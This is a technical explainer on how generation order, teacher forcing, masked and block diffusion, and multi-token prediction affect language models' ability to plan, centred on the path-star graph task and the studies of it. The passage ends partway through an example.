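# How generation order shapes language models' failures at planning and constraint satisfaction

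## Generation order: what it is and where it enters

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Generation order is the order in which a model fixes the tokens of its output. Most models are autoregressive, which means they generate tokens from left to right, adding each token to the input before generating the next and never revising earlier ones.

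Critics have long suspected that generating text from left to right limits what language models can do. People solving a maze or a Sudoku often settle a late part before an early one, and a left-to-right model cannot write its output in that order. This suspicion was hard to test while nearly every capable model generated text in the same order. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), that changed around 2024, when diffusion language models began to match left-to-right models at small scale. Diffusion models start from a blank or scrambled sequence and fill it in over several passes. Google, NVIDIA and Inception have since released large ones.

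### Why order costs a perfect model nothing

There is a simple argument that order should not matter at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call it the chain-rule defence. Take a sequence of three tokens. The chain rule of probability lets us write its joint probability from the left or from the right:

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)$$

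$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3) = p(x_3)\,p(x_2\mid x_3)\,p(x_1\mid x_2,x_3)$$

Each line is a factorization. The first holds because $p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_1,x_2)/p(x_1)$ and $p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)=p(x_1,x_2,x_3)/p(x_1,x_2)$, so everything in the product cancels except the joint probability. The second works the same way.

Suppose a language has only three sentences: "the dog barks" with probability 0.5, "the dogs bark" with 0.3, and "a dog barks" with 0.2. From left to right, the word probabilities for "the dog barks" are 0.8 for "the", 0.625 for "dog" given "the", and 1 for "barks" given "the dog". From right to left, they are 0.7 for "barks", 1 for "dog" given "barks", and 5/7 for "the" given "dog barks". The product is 0.5 in both orders.

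The same holds for any number of variables. As *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) points out, K variables have K! chain rules, one for each ordering. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain what this means for training. A model's loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to the correct tokens, and it cannot fall below the entropy of the text. That entropy is the same in every order, so if training in one order ends with a higher loss than training in another, that order was harder for the model to learn.

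### What changes for a real model

The chain rule does not account for two limits on a real network, which has to learn each conditional probability from finite data and compute it with a limited number of operations.

In the toy language, generating from the left leaves the uncertainty in the first two words, which determine the last. Generating from the right makes the middle word the predictable one instead. With real text, order also affects how fast a model learns. Xue and colleagues trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on the same web text in different orders. Training converged much faster left to right than in a single fixed random order, and an order that shuffled tokens only within small blocks fell in between. Each network had one prediction to learn per position, so the number of predictions cannot explain the gap. Presumably the words just before a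 token are a better guide to it than words scattered across the text.

Order also changes how much a model must compute before a given token. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, recall an old example with a cryptographic hash, a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to invert. Put a random number and its hash in one sequence. If the number comes first, the model has only to calculate the hash. If the hash comes first, the model has to invert it. The joint probability is identical, but one of the two orders contains a step that no feasible computation can carry out. (Kim and colleagues find the example too contrived to settle much about real data, and go on to build milder ones.)

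Generation order also affects when a model commits to an answer. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after. Gemma 4, a left-to-right model running without its thinking mode, had to fix its answer before writing any of the steps that lead to it. It wrote −1, worked through the steps, arrived at −25 and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model that Google DeepMind made by further training Gemma 4, also had −1 as its leading candidate at first, but it changed the answer to −15 and then to −25 as it developed the reasoning, and finished in five passes. The example isolates the problem of early commitment, but it is a single case chosen by the developer, and the instruction to answer first was mostly responsible for the error,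 since Gemma 4's own working was correct.

### Teacher forcing and left-to-right generation

"Next-token prediction" can refer to what a model does in training or in use, and people often conflate the two when arguing about planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan define them separately.

The training procedure is teacher forcing, a method that goes back to Williams and Zipser in 1989. Given a prompt $p$ and a correct answer $r_1,\dots,r_n$, training adjusts the model to maximize

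$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

During training, the tokens after the bar are always the correct ones, whatever the model would have written. Because the whole answer exists in advance, the network can learn from every position in parallel, as *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) notes, but it has to generate one token at a time.

In use, the model conditions on its own output instead of the correct answer. It draws $\hat r_1$, then draws $\hat r_2$ given $\hat r_1$, and so on. The measure of success also changes. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) contrasts a training loss that scores every token given the correct prefix with an evaluation that runs the model on its own prefixes and scores only the final token.

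Teacher-forced training and left-to-right generation fail differently. A common criticism of left-to-right models is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan classify this as a failure of execution, because it assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and makes only occasional errors, which an outer program that checks the work and backtracks might correct. Teacher forcing can fail earlier, during training, and leave the model with a bad predictor even on the kind of problem it trained on. This happens in the path-star task, where the model must find the one path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given goal. An outer program can't extract the plan in this case because the model never learned one.

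### Masked diffusion

Image diffusion adds random noise to a picture and trains a network to remove it. Text has no obvious equivalent of slightly noisy pixels, so text diffusion usually hides tokens behind a special mask symbol instead. Kuleshov and colleagues describe the standard method.

To train on one sequence $x$, draw a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Replace each token with the mask, independently, with probability $t$. Feed the damaged sequence $x_t$ to the network, which outputs a probability distribution for every hidden position. The loss counts only those positions:

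$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\ \text{hidden}} -\log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_t)\right]$$

A masking rate of $t$ hides a fraction $t$ of the tokens on average, so the factor $1/t$ stops heavily masked examples from dominating the total. The resulting loss is an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$, which a left-to-right model minimizes directly. BERT, Google's older fill-in-the-blank model, is trained in nearly the same way. The main difference is that the masking rate here is random, so the model trains on everything from a single masked token to a fully masked sequence, which allows it to generate text from scratch.

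Generation starts with a mask at every position. The network predicts a token for each masked position, and the sampler picks a few positions, draws tokens for them, and discards the other predictions. The network then runs again on the partly filled sequence, and this repeats until no masks are left. The plain version picks positions at random, but most systems use adaptive decoding, which picks those where the model's confidence is highest. Filling several positions per pass saves time, but tokens drawn in the same pass cannot be conditioned on one another.

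Plain masked diffusion does not correct its own mistakes, although diffusion models have a reputation for doing so. Its training examples contain hidden tokens but never wrong ones, so the model gets no practice at replacing a token, and a filled position stays filled during generation. Kuleshov and colleagues list several remedies. The sampler can mask some filled positions again. Developers can also corrupt the training text with random tokens instead of masks, as in DiffusionGemma, so that the network learns to overwrite tokens that look wrong. Masked diffusion also has a gap between training and use, similar to the one in teacher forcing, because the visible tokens come from real text during training but from the model during generation.

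Random masking amounts to training in all orders at once. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) treats this equivalence as well known, and Xue and colleagues write out the masked diffusion loss as the ordinary next-token loss averaged over every permutation of the positions. For a sequence of length L, a left-to-right model learns L prediction problems, while a masked model faces exponentially many, as Kim and colleagues stress. The masked model's total is L·2^(L−1), because each of the L targets can be predicted from any subset of the other L−1 tokens. With three tokens, that is 12 problems instead of 3. With 100 tokens, it is about 6 × 10³¹ instead of 100, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

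Some of the prediction problems that masked training misses are the only ones a left-to-right model trains on. In *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, Hou and Kwok (2026) calculated that masked training on 1,024-token sequences has about a 10⁻³¹⁰ chance per draw of producing a left-to-right context for position 512, in which all earlier tokens are visible and position 512 and all later tokens are hidden.

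Nothing guarantees that one network's answers to so many problems will agree, and in practice they don't. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) used the diffusion model LLaDA-2.1-mini to score 128-token continuations of 1,000 web texts, revealing the tokens of each continuation in different orders. By the chain rule, the scores should have been equal. They ranged from −3.00 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability) for left to right to −3.49 for an order that always revealed the correct token to which the model gave the lowest probability. Nobody would use that last order in practice, and it requires knowing the answer, so the 0.49-nat gap is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The gap still means that the model has no single joint probability for the text. A left-to-right model cannot have this defect, because it has only one factorization, and the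 product of its terms defines the joint probability.

### Block diffusion

In *Block Diffusion*, Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) set out to remove three practical drawbacks of full-sequence masked diffusion. The output length is fixed in advance, the likelihoods are worse than those of left-to-right models, and the model cannot reuse earlier computation. A left-to-right model stores its intermediate results for past tokens (the "KV cache"), but in full-sequence masked diffusion every position depends on every other, so filling one blank changes the results everywhere.

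Their solution cuts the sequence into blocks and factorizes over those:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p_\theta(x^{b} \mid x^{1},\dots,x^{b-1})$$

The model starts with one fully masked block, fills it in by masked diffusion, stores the results, and moves on to the next. This lets it generate output of any length without recomputing finished blocks.

Block size determines how close a model is to left-to-right generation or to full-sequence diffusion. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) treated a left-to-right model as block diffusion with one-token blocks. They raised the block size in stages to 4,096 tokens, so that each training sequence was a single block, trained at length at that size, and then reduced the blocks to around 32 tokens. Developers often build block models from an existing left-to-right model instead of from scratch. Many of the strongest recent diffusion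 models use blocks, and Hou and Kwok attribute the trend to two practical advantages, exact cache reuse and flexible output length. Nemotron Diffusion uses blocks of 16 tokens, LLaDA uses 32, and DiffusionGemma uses 256.

Differences between models don't always come from generation order. Arriola and colleagues trained a model with blocks of one token, which gave it the same order as a left-to-right model and, on average, the same training objective. Its measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better) was still worse, with an upper bound of 25.56 against 22.88 for the left-to-right model. Random masking left half the tokens out of each update, which made training noisier. The gap disappeared when they masked every token.

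Blocks also restrict the order in which a diffusion model can generate tokens. With blocks of 32, the model can finalize the tokens within a block in any order, but it cannot finalize token 33 until the first 32 are final. At one token per cell, an 81-cell Sudoku grid fits in one DiffusionGemma block but not in one LLaDA block. Even DiffusionGemma, which can revise any token in the current block, cannot change that block after moving to the next.

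(Some models that trained on full sequences also decode block by block. That is only a sampling choice. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) notes that such models still need attention over the whole sequence, so exact caching remains out of reach.)

### Order on the page, order of fixing, order of computation

A left-to-right model fixes tokens in the order a person reads them, but a diffusion model can fix them in a different order. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the two orders agree using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. τ is the number of token pairs fixed in reading order minus the number fixed in reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. Strict left-to-right generation scores 1, while four tokens fixed in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 have one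 reversed pair out of six and score 0.67. A 100-billion-parameter LLaDA model scored above 0.8 within blocks on mathematics, reasoning and code, so it mostly worked from left to right even though it was free to use another order.

The order in which a network works things out internally can also differ from the order in which it writes them. A left-to-right model on the path-star task could, in principle, trace the path back from the goal inside its layers and then write it forwards. In diffusion models this difference can be observed, because the network makes a prediction for every blank long before the sampler accepts it. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) tracked these predictions in LLaDA 8B on school mathematics problems where the final output contained the right answer. With the cue "Answer:" added to the prompt, the right answer was already the top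 prediction a quarter of the way through decoding in 59.7% of cases. Without the cue the figure was 7.9%, so marking a slot for the answer seems to matter a great deal. Either way, the point at which a token becomes final is a poor guide to when the model arrived at it.

Generation order is also distinct from the direction of attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on other positions when making a prediction. Causal attention reaches only positions earlier in the input, while bidirectional attention reaches both sides. Bidirectional attention and free generation order can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same property. Xue and colleagues built a model with causal attention that generates in any order by feeding it the tokens in shuffled order and specifying which position to predict next. Conversely, Yao forced LLaDA-2.1-mini to fill each block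 strictly left to right. Yao cautions that this does not make it an ordinary left-to-right model, since each prediction still attends to the masked positions ahead.

Most comparisons between the two families change attention and generation order together. Xue and colleagues held order constant and varied attention, and found that attention matters by itself. On the same any-order task, the causal version had worse perplexity than the bidirectional one, and matched it only when they averaged its predictions over several shufflings of the same context.

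## How next-token training can miss the first step of a plan

The best-known evidence that teacher forcing can leave a model unable to plan comes from the path-star task. Bachmann and Nagarajan made the task about as easy as a planning problem can be, so that its difficulty couldn't explain a failure. Every model they trained on it with ordinary teacher forcing did no better than guessing. Later researchers reproduced the failure, disputed the explanation, and found several small changes that make the task learnable.

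### The path-star task

All arms of the star have the same length, and the goal is the last node of one of them. Take a graph with two arms, 7-3-9 and 7-4-1, and let the goal be 1. The prompt lists the edges in random order, each with the node nearer the centre first, and then gives the start and the goal:

`4 1 | 7 3 | 3 9 | 7 4 / 7 1 =`

The correct answer is 7 4 1.

Working forwards from 7 starts with a choice between an edge to 3 and an edge to 4, and neither edge contains any hint about which is right. Working backwards from 1 avoids this choice, because the only edge into 1 comes from 4 and the only edge into 4 comes from 7.

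This toy graph is too easy for an experiment, because a single backward lookup from the goal gives the first node after the centre. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that a model can learn such a lookup directly. The arms of their smallest graphs have five nodes, counting the centre, so finding that first node takes three backward lookups. If we extend the second arm to 7-4-1-8-2 and make 2 the goal, the model has to go from 2 to 8, from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 4 before it can write 4.

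### Why the first node is hard to learn

Under teacher forcing, the model already has the correct 7 4 in its input when it predicts the next node, so it can find the one edge in the prompt that starts with 4 and copy the other end without using the goal. It can predict every later node the same way, on an arm of any length. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

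More training data doesn't get rid of the Clever Hans cheat, because the cheat fits every training example perfectly. It uses one part of the answer to predict the next, which works only when the model is given the correct answer so far. It therefore fails on new problems of exactly the kind the model trained on. The shortcuts that researchers usually find in language models tend to link some feature of the question to the answer instead, and they fail when the questions change, for instance when the numbers in a multiplication get longer.

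The cheat fails at one point. Two edges start with 7, so copying an edge cannot settle the first step. Once the model has learned to copy, it predicts all the other nodes correctly and they contribute almost nothing to the loss. What remains is

$$-\log p_\theta(v_1 \mid p),$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $v_1$ is the first node after the centre.

In principle, the model could still learn the backward search from this one token, because predicting it reliably on new graphs requires finding the right arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search is very hard to discover this way. They picture the model assembling a chain of $l$ small routines from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates. Each candidate might, for example, find a node in the edge list and return the token $k$ places before it, with a different $k$ for each. The right chain repeats the routine "find the node before this one".

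If the model had to predict 8, 1 and 4 from the prompt alone, it could learn this chain in stages. Getting 8 takes one backward lookup from the goal, 1 takes two and 4 takes three, so each correct routine would lower the loss. Teacher forcing removes the stages, because the cheat already gives 1 and 8. Only 4 is left, and it brings no partial credit. One wrong routine sends the trace to some unrelated part of the graph, and the final output is then no better than if every routine had been wrong. A learner in that position has to try whole chains, and there are $|\mathcal{C}|^l$ of them. Hence the bound: learning from the leading token alone takes time

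$$\Omega\left(|\mathcal{C}|^{l}\right),$$

which means that the time grows at least in proportion to that number. Ten candidates and a chain of five give 100,000 possibilities. A chain of twenty gives 10²⁰.

The bound rests on strong assumptions. The task must require a composition of $l$ discrete routines, and changing any one of them must completely change the leading tokens. Nothing else may make the right composition easier to learn, but Bachmann and Nagarajan list several things that might. Pretraining may already have taught the model to find paths step by step. The arms may be short, or the graph may be so small that the model can memorize every ordering of the edges. A learner may also be inclined to repeat one routine, in which case it has only $|\mathcal{C}|$ chains to test, ten instead of 10²⁰. This exception is awkward for the bound because the right chain in the path-star task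 does repeat one routine. They also note that a transformer can trace a path in parallel instead of step by step, which would undermine the first assumption.

The bound is a reason to expect trouble with the first node, but it doesn't prove that a transformer must have trouble on this task. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their case as empirical and conceptual, and it depends mostly on the experiments.

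### What the models learned

For each type of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples and drew the node names from 100 numbers. The test graphs had the same number and length of arms as the training graphs, so unfamiliar sizes could not explain a failure. The node names and the order of the edges changed from graph to graph, which ruled out simple memorization.

The experiments used three models: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer trained from random weights; GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model pretrained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent model without attention. The small models trained for up to 500 passes through the data in case they generalized late. An answer counted as correct only if the whole path was right.

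A model that picks an arm at random and follows it to the end scores $1/d$ on a graph with $d$ arms. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, in percent:

| Arms × nodes per arm | Chance | Standard training | Cheat test | Path reversed | Correct prefix hidden | First node only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 50.4 |
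| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 18.9 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

After standard training, the model performed at chance. GPT-Mini and Mamba did about the same on the first four types of graph, but they scored zero on graphs with 20 arms. On those graphs, all three models fit even the training data poorly.

To find out what the model had learned instead, Bachmann and Nagarajan used the cheat test, in which they wrote a random neighbour of the centre into the answer as its first step and let the model continue. On the first four types of graph, GPT-2 Large almost always followed that neighbour's arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there. When they gave GPT-Mini the correct first node, it wrote the rest of the path with hardly any errors, even on arms of 40 nodes. Compounding errors therefore can't explain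 the failure, which happens at the first step.

Reversing the path means training the model to write 1 4 7 instead of 7 4 1. Each step is then a single lookup, because only one edge ends in any given node. All three models scored above 96% on the first four types of graph, and GPT-2 Large also solved the one with 20 arms. The reversed model still trains by teacher forcing and generates one token at a time, so these alone don't cause the failure, which also depends on the order of the answer. But reversal also makes the task easier, because the model can write down each step of the backward search, whereas in the forward version it must complete the whole search before writing the first step.

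The experiment with a hidden prefix keeps the forward order and removes the cheat. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with copies of one uninformative token, written here as $\ast$, and kept the targets as they were:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid p, \underbrace{\ast,\dots,\ast}_{i-1})$$

The model now has to work out every node from the prompt alone. On four of the six graph types that they tried, including one with two arms of ten nodes, GPT-2 Large learned this almost perfectly. Its accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, as one would expect from a model that was learning to work backwards. This is the most telling positive result of the paper, since the model had to compute the whole path before writing any of it. It is also a patchy one. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest graphs and Mamba on none. In most of the failures the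 model could not even fit the training data, probably because there was no longer an easy way to start. (A related objective, which hides a random selection of tokens, reliably solved the task in *The Factorization Curse* (2024).)

The last column matters most for the later dispute. Here the model had to predict only the first node, so there was no path to copy and no cheat to learn. It still scored at chance, so the first node is hard to learn by itself. The cheat seems to do harm by letting the model predict the later nodes through copying, so that they no longer help it learn the first one, rather than by trapping the model in a bad state.

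Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version of the same pattern in three-digit addition. GPT-Mini learned fastest when it wrote the sum from the last digit to the first, the order people use when they carry. It learned more slowly when training hid the correct prefix, and slowest with standard training. It is less clear what the cheat would be here, but the leading digits may leak information about the later ones. For example, when two single digits add up to ten or more, the sum starts with 1 and its units digit is more likely to be small.

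### What a left-to-right model can represent

A model might fail at the path-star task either because it cannot represent the solution or because training does not find it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) separated these two explanations. It first reproduced the failure with smaller, six-layer models and ten times as many training examples. No run learned the original task across 11 random starts for each number of arms from two to five.

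To show that a solution exists, Frydenlund wrote programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the layers of a transformer. A valid RASP program proves that some transformer can solve the task, but not that training will find it. The simplest programs move along the arms one edge at a time and need a number of layers proportional to the arm length. Another program doubles the distance at each step, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the arm length.

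One of the programs works for a decoder-only model, the usual left-to-right design with causal attention throughout, but it is more complicated than the others. In the worked example, the edge 7 4 has to connect to the edge 4 1. With causal attention, the edge that comes later in the prompt has to make the connection, because the earlier one cannot attend to it. The prompt lists the edges in random order, so the model needs one rule for when the next edge along the arm has already appeared and another for when it comes later.

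This suggested that some of the difficulty lay in reading the graph, and Frydenlund tested that by changing the prompt. In one version, the edges of each arm stayed together and in order, and only the order of the arms varied. Decoder-only models then learned the task in every run with two arms, but in only one run of 11 with five. When the question also came before the graph, so that the model received the goal before the edges, every run succeeded for every number of arms. However, keeping the arms intact makes the task much easier, because the first node always sits a fixed number of places before the goal and the model can count back. Putting the question first while leaving the edges scrambled did not help at all.

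Overfitting was another obstacle. With two arms of five nodes and 100 possible names, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal, so a training set of two million will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. The model therefore gets little evidence that the answer depends on the goal, and it can learn accidental patterns among the other nodes instead. Frydenlund reduced the overfitting by adding copies of each graph with a different goal, but decoder-only models given scrambled edges still never learned the task.

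Other designs did better with these paired graphs. An encoder-decoder model, which reads the prompt with bidirectional attention and then writes the answer from left to right, learned the task in three of 11 runs on graphs with three arms and in one run on graphs with two. This model was trained with teacher forcing, so even these few successes show that teacher forcing does not rule out learning the task. The most reliable design was an encoder-only model, which uses bidirectional attention throughout and is trained to fill in randomly hidden nodes of the answer. A larger version succeeded in every run with two, three or five arms and in 10 of 11 runs with four.

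This encoder-only model is close to a masked diffusion model and could fill in positions in any order. Frydenlund found that it did not use the easy order, in which it would place the goal in the last position and then fill in the arm backwards, one lookup at a time. Once it had learned the task, it produced the whole arm in a single pass as accurately as over several. Frydenlund allows that this may be specific to this task, but it is a reason not to assume that a model able to generate in any order will learn a helpful one.

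### What it can learn

At that point no decoder-only model had learned the task with scrambled edges and ordinary teacher forcing. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that one can. The models were small, with eight layers, and each trained on 100 million examples. The question came first, and the program generated new graphs throughout training so that the model could not overfit to a fixed set. These conditions alone were not enough, and every run on the unchanged task failed, even on graphs of only nine nodes.

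Frydenlund then made one change at a time:

- The edges of each arm appear in order from the centre outwards, though mixed in with the edges of other arms. The model then needs only one of the two rules for connecting edges.
- Training hides some of the correct earlier nodes in the answer or replaces them with wrong ones.
- Most of the training graphs are trees, in which the arm with the goal forks again further along. The test graphs are still path-stars.
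- The question names any node on the arm during training, and always the last one in the test.
- The arms vary in length during training.

The table gives the percentage of runs that learned to write more than 95% of paths correctly. Each setting had five runs, so each run counts for 20 percentage points. A dash means Frydenlund did not report the setting.

| Change | 2 arms × 5 nodes | 5 × 5 | 2 × 7 | 5 × 7 | 2 × 9 |
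|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Edges in order along each arm | 100 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Some correct nodes hidden or replaced | 80 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Training on forked trees | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Any node on the arm as goal | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | – |
| Varied arm lengths | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The last row slightly overstates performance at the length shown, because the test also included shorter arms. All five changes keep next-token prediction and teacher forcing. The next section covers other approaches, including multi-token prediction and training on the graph description as well as the answer.

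The results are evidence against the idea that the cheat must be removed before the model can learn to plan. When the arm length varies, the model can still cheat by copying an edge at every step after the first, yet it learns the first step as well. In the runs that learned the task with ordered edges, Frydenlund found that the models seemed to keep using the cheat for the later nodes. This makes sense because copying the next edge is correct once the first node is correct.

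Frydenlund's alternative explanation is that the model needs shorter versions of the same problem. With varied arm lengths, some examples require one backward lookup, others two and others three, so the model can learn the search in stages. Naming a nearer node as the goal has the same effect. On a forked tree, the model must make a new choice at each fork, and the goal is closer at the later forks. Hiding some of the correct nodes forces the model to trace several edges at once for part of the answer. In the original task, every example has the full length, and being given the correct previous node makes each intermediate prediction trivial. Frydenlund calls this "supervision adulteration", meaning that the extra information in the input prevents the model from learning what it otherwise would from the targets.

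In both this account and the original, the correct prefix makes the later nodes useless for learning the search, and the first node is very hard to learn alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan had already described the lost targets as intermediate supervision. The two accounts differ on the remedy and on how much follows from the failure. The training objective would have to change if the cheat itself were the obstacle, but a better mix of examples can be enough if the obstacle is the missing stages. Most natural data is more mixed than a set of graphs that all have the same shape.

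Frydenlund also questions whether planning is the hard part. In one experiment, the model first had to write a list that paired the first node of every arm with the last. This required following each arm from end to end, but not choosing between them. Only four of 80 runs succeeded on the task. In the others, the model typically listed the first nodes correctly but matched them to end nodes at chance. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm from scattered edges. That seems right for this task, but it is less clear that it rules out a problem with lookahead, since much of lookahead is tracing a chain of dependencies back from a goal.

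The remedies are fragile. Naming any node as the goal worked in 16 of 20 runs on arms of five nodes under Frydenlund's conditions, but in only 3 of 20 when the data set was fixed and the question came last, as in the original experiments. Someone who tried it a few times in that setup could easily have concluded that it does not work. All the changes also became less effective as the graphs grew. At 12 nodes per arm, none of those in the table succeeded in more than one run of five. Frydenlund explains that the changes that worked can all be understood as supplying the shorter problems, but not why those problems are necessary.

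### Learning to search in more general graphs

Around the same time, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers on a wider class of graphs, with considerable success (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024). The prompt gave a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and the model had to name only the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The main model had six layers and bidirectional attention, and was trained on 883 million examples.

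How well the model searched depended on the mix of graphs it was trained on. In randomly generated graphs, the model rarely has to look more than one or two steps ahead, and longer searches are exponentially rarer. A model trained on such graphs did badly when the goal was further away, even at distances that occurred in training. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced training set in which every search depth was equally common and simple heuristics did not help. The same architecture, trained on the same number of examples from this set, answered almost perfectly on all three kinds of test graph, including star-shaped ones.

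According to the argument about lost supervision, this search should have been intractable, because the model had a single target token per graph and no later nodes to learn from. The model learned it anyway, most likely because its training mixed easy and hard examples, as Frydenlund argues. The bidirectional attention probably helped too, and the amount of data may have as well, which makes the result harder to compare with the original task.

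Saparov and colleagues also examined how the trained model searches. For each node, the model records which other nodes can be reached from that node, or which can reach it, and each layer merges these records. In the extended example, an early layer can establish that 4 leads to 1 and that 8 leads to 2, and the next can connect 4 through 1 to 8. The distance the records cover can double at every layer, so a model with few layers can search many steps ahead. Frydenlund's logarithmic program uses the same idea, but here the model learned it in training, unaided. The learned method was not fully general, however. After training on searches of up to 12 steps, the model could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps but not longer ones.

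With model size fixed, the share of runs that learned the task still fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did not learn it more reliably, and decoder-only models showed the same trend. Letting the model write out its search step by step made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult. Saparov and colleagues take this as a sign that scale alone will not produce robust search, though they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. The models they trained were tiny, and the graphs had no meaning that a pretrained model could use.

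A theoretical result points to the same role for the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the simpler problem of whether two nodes are connected at all. It proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve this problem for graphs with a diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between nodes) of up to $3^L$, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. Training graphs within that limit push the model towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the model towards a crude heuristic that counts the edges at each node. Ordinary transformers also learned the exact algorithm when their training graphs were kept within the limit. Harder training examples can therefore keep a model from learning a method that it has the capacity to carry out.

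### How far the failure reaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan expected the problem to extend well beyond graphs. Their example is a story in which a friend turns on the hero and later proves to have been a double agent. The writer has to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. In the finished text, however, the betrayal and the backstory come before the revelation, so a model trained on that text can predict the revelation from them without learning that the writer had to plan it first. They conjectured that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then improvise explanations for them. They did not test this, and said it was unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text generation.

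Frydenlund doubts that this failure extends beyond the path-star task, at least to nearly the same degree, because small changes are enough to make the task learnable. That view seems more likely to be right for text in general, since stories and arguments vary in length and some require very little planning, which gives a model easier cases to learn from. The risk is greater in synthetic training data for reasoning, where every example may have the same form and each line of the solution may follow mechanically from the one before.

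In the original experiments, when the edges were scrambled and every training example required the full search, a left-to-right model could fit 200,000 examples perfectly and still choose the first step at random, because the correct prefix made the rest of the answer too easy to predict. This establishes a failure of learning, but it doesn't show that left-to-right models are incapable of lookahead. The RASP program shows that a decoder-only transformer can represent the solution, and Frydenlund's later runs show that teacher forcing can find one on small graphs. Whether training can do the same on large graphs is still an open question, and the difficulties that Saparov and colleagues found with bidirectional attention suggest that generation order is not the only obstacle.

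## Learning to work backwards from the goal

The path-star task is hard only when the model starts from the centre. On the arm 7-4-1-8-2, a model that starts from the centre, 7, has to choose an arm, while one that starts from the goal, 2, can follow the only edge into each node back to the centre.

Researchers have found two ways to get models to work backwards from the goal, which is the easy direction. Multi-token prediction keeps left-to-right generation but changes the training objective, and the model learns to work backwards inside its layers before it writes the first node. Masked diffusion lets the model write the last nodes first, so it never has to do the whole search at once.

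### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several future tokens at once from the same prefix. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, use a version that Gloeckle and colleagues introduced in 2024. One shared network feeds $k$ separate output layers, called heads, and head $m$ predicts the token $m$ places ahead. The loss averages over the heads:

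$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token training. The prefix still comes from the correct answer, so training still uses teacher forcing. After training, Huang and colleagues generate with the first head alone, one token at a time. Any improvement must therefore come from what the shared network has learned.

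The extra heads restore some of the predictions that teacher forcing makes trivial. After the 7 in 7 4 1 8 2, the first head has to predict 4, the second 1, the third 8 and the fourth 2. The answer so far doesn't include the nodes in between, so the model can't just copy the next edge. The later heads therefore train the model on the shorter searches that ordinary training on the path-star task lacks.

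On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, a model with one extra head solved 100% of the test graphs after training on 500,000 examples. The next-token model stayed at chance, 50%, no matter how much data it was trained on.

### What the extra head teaches the network

Huang and colleagues explain this result with a proof about a very small case, a simplified two-layer transformer on stars with two arms of three nodes. Their prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the start. For the arms 7-3-9 and 7-4-1 with 1 as the goal, it could be:

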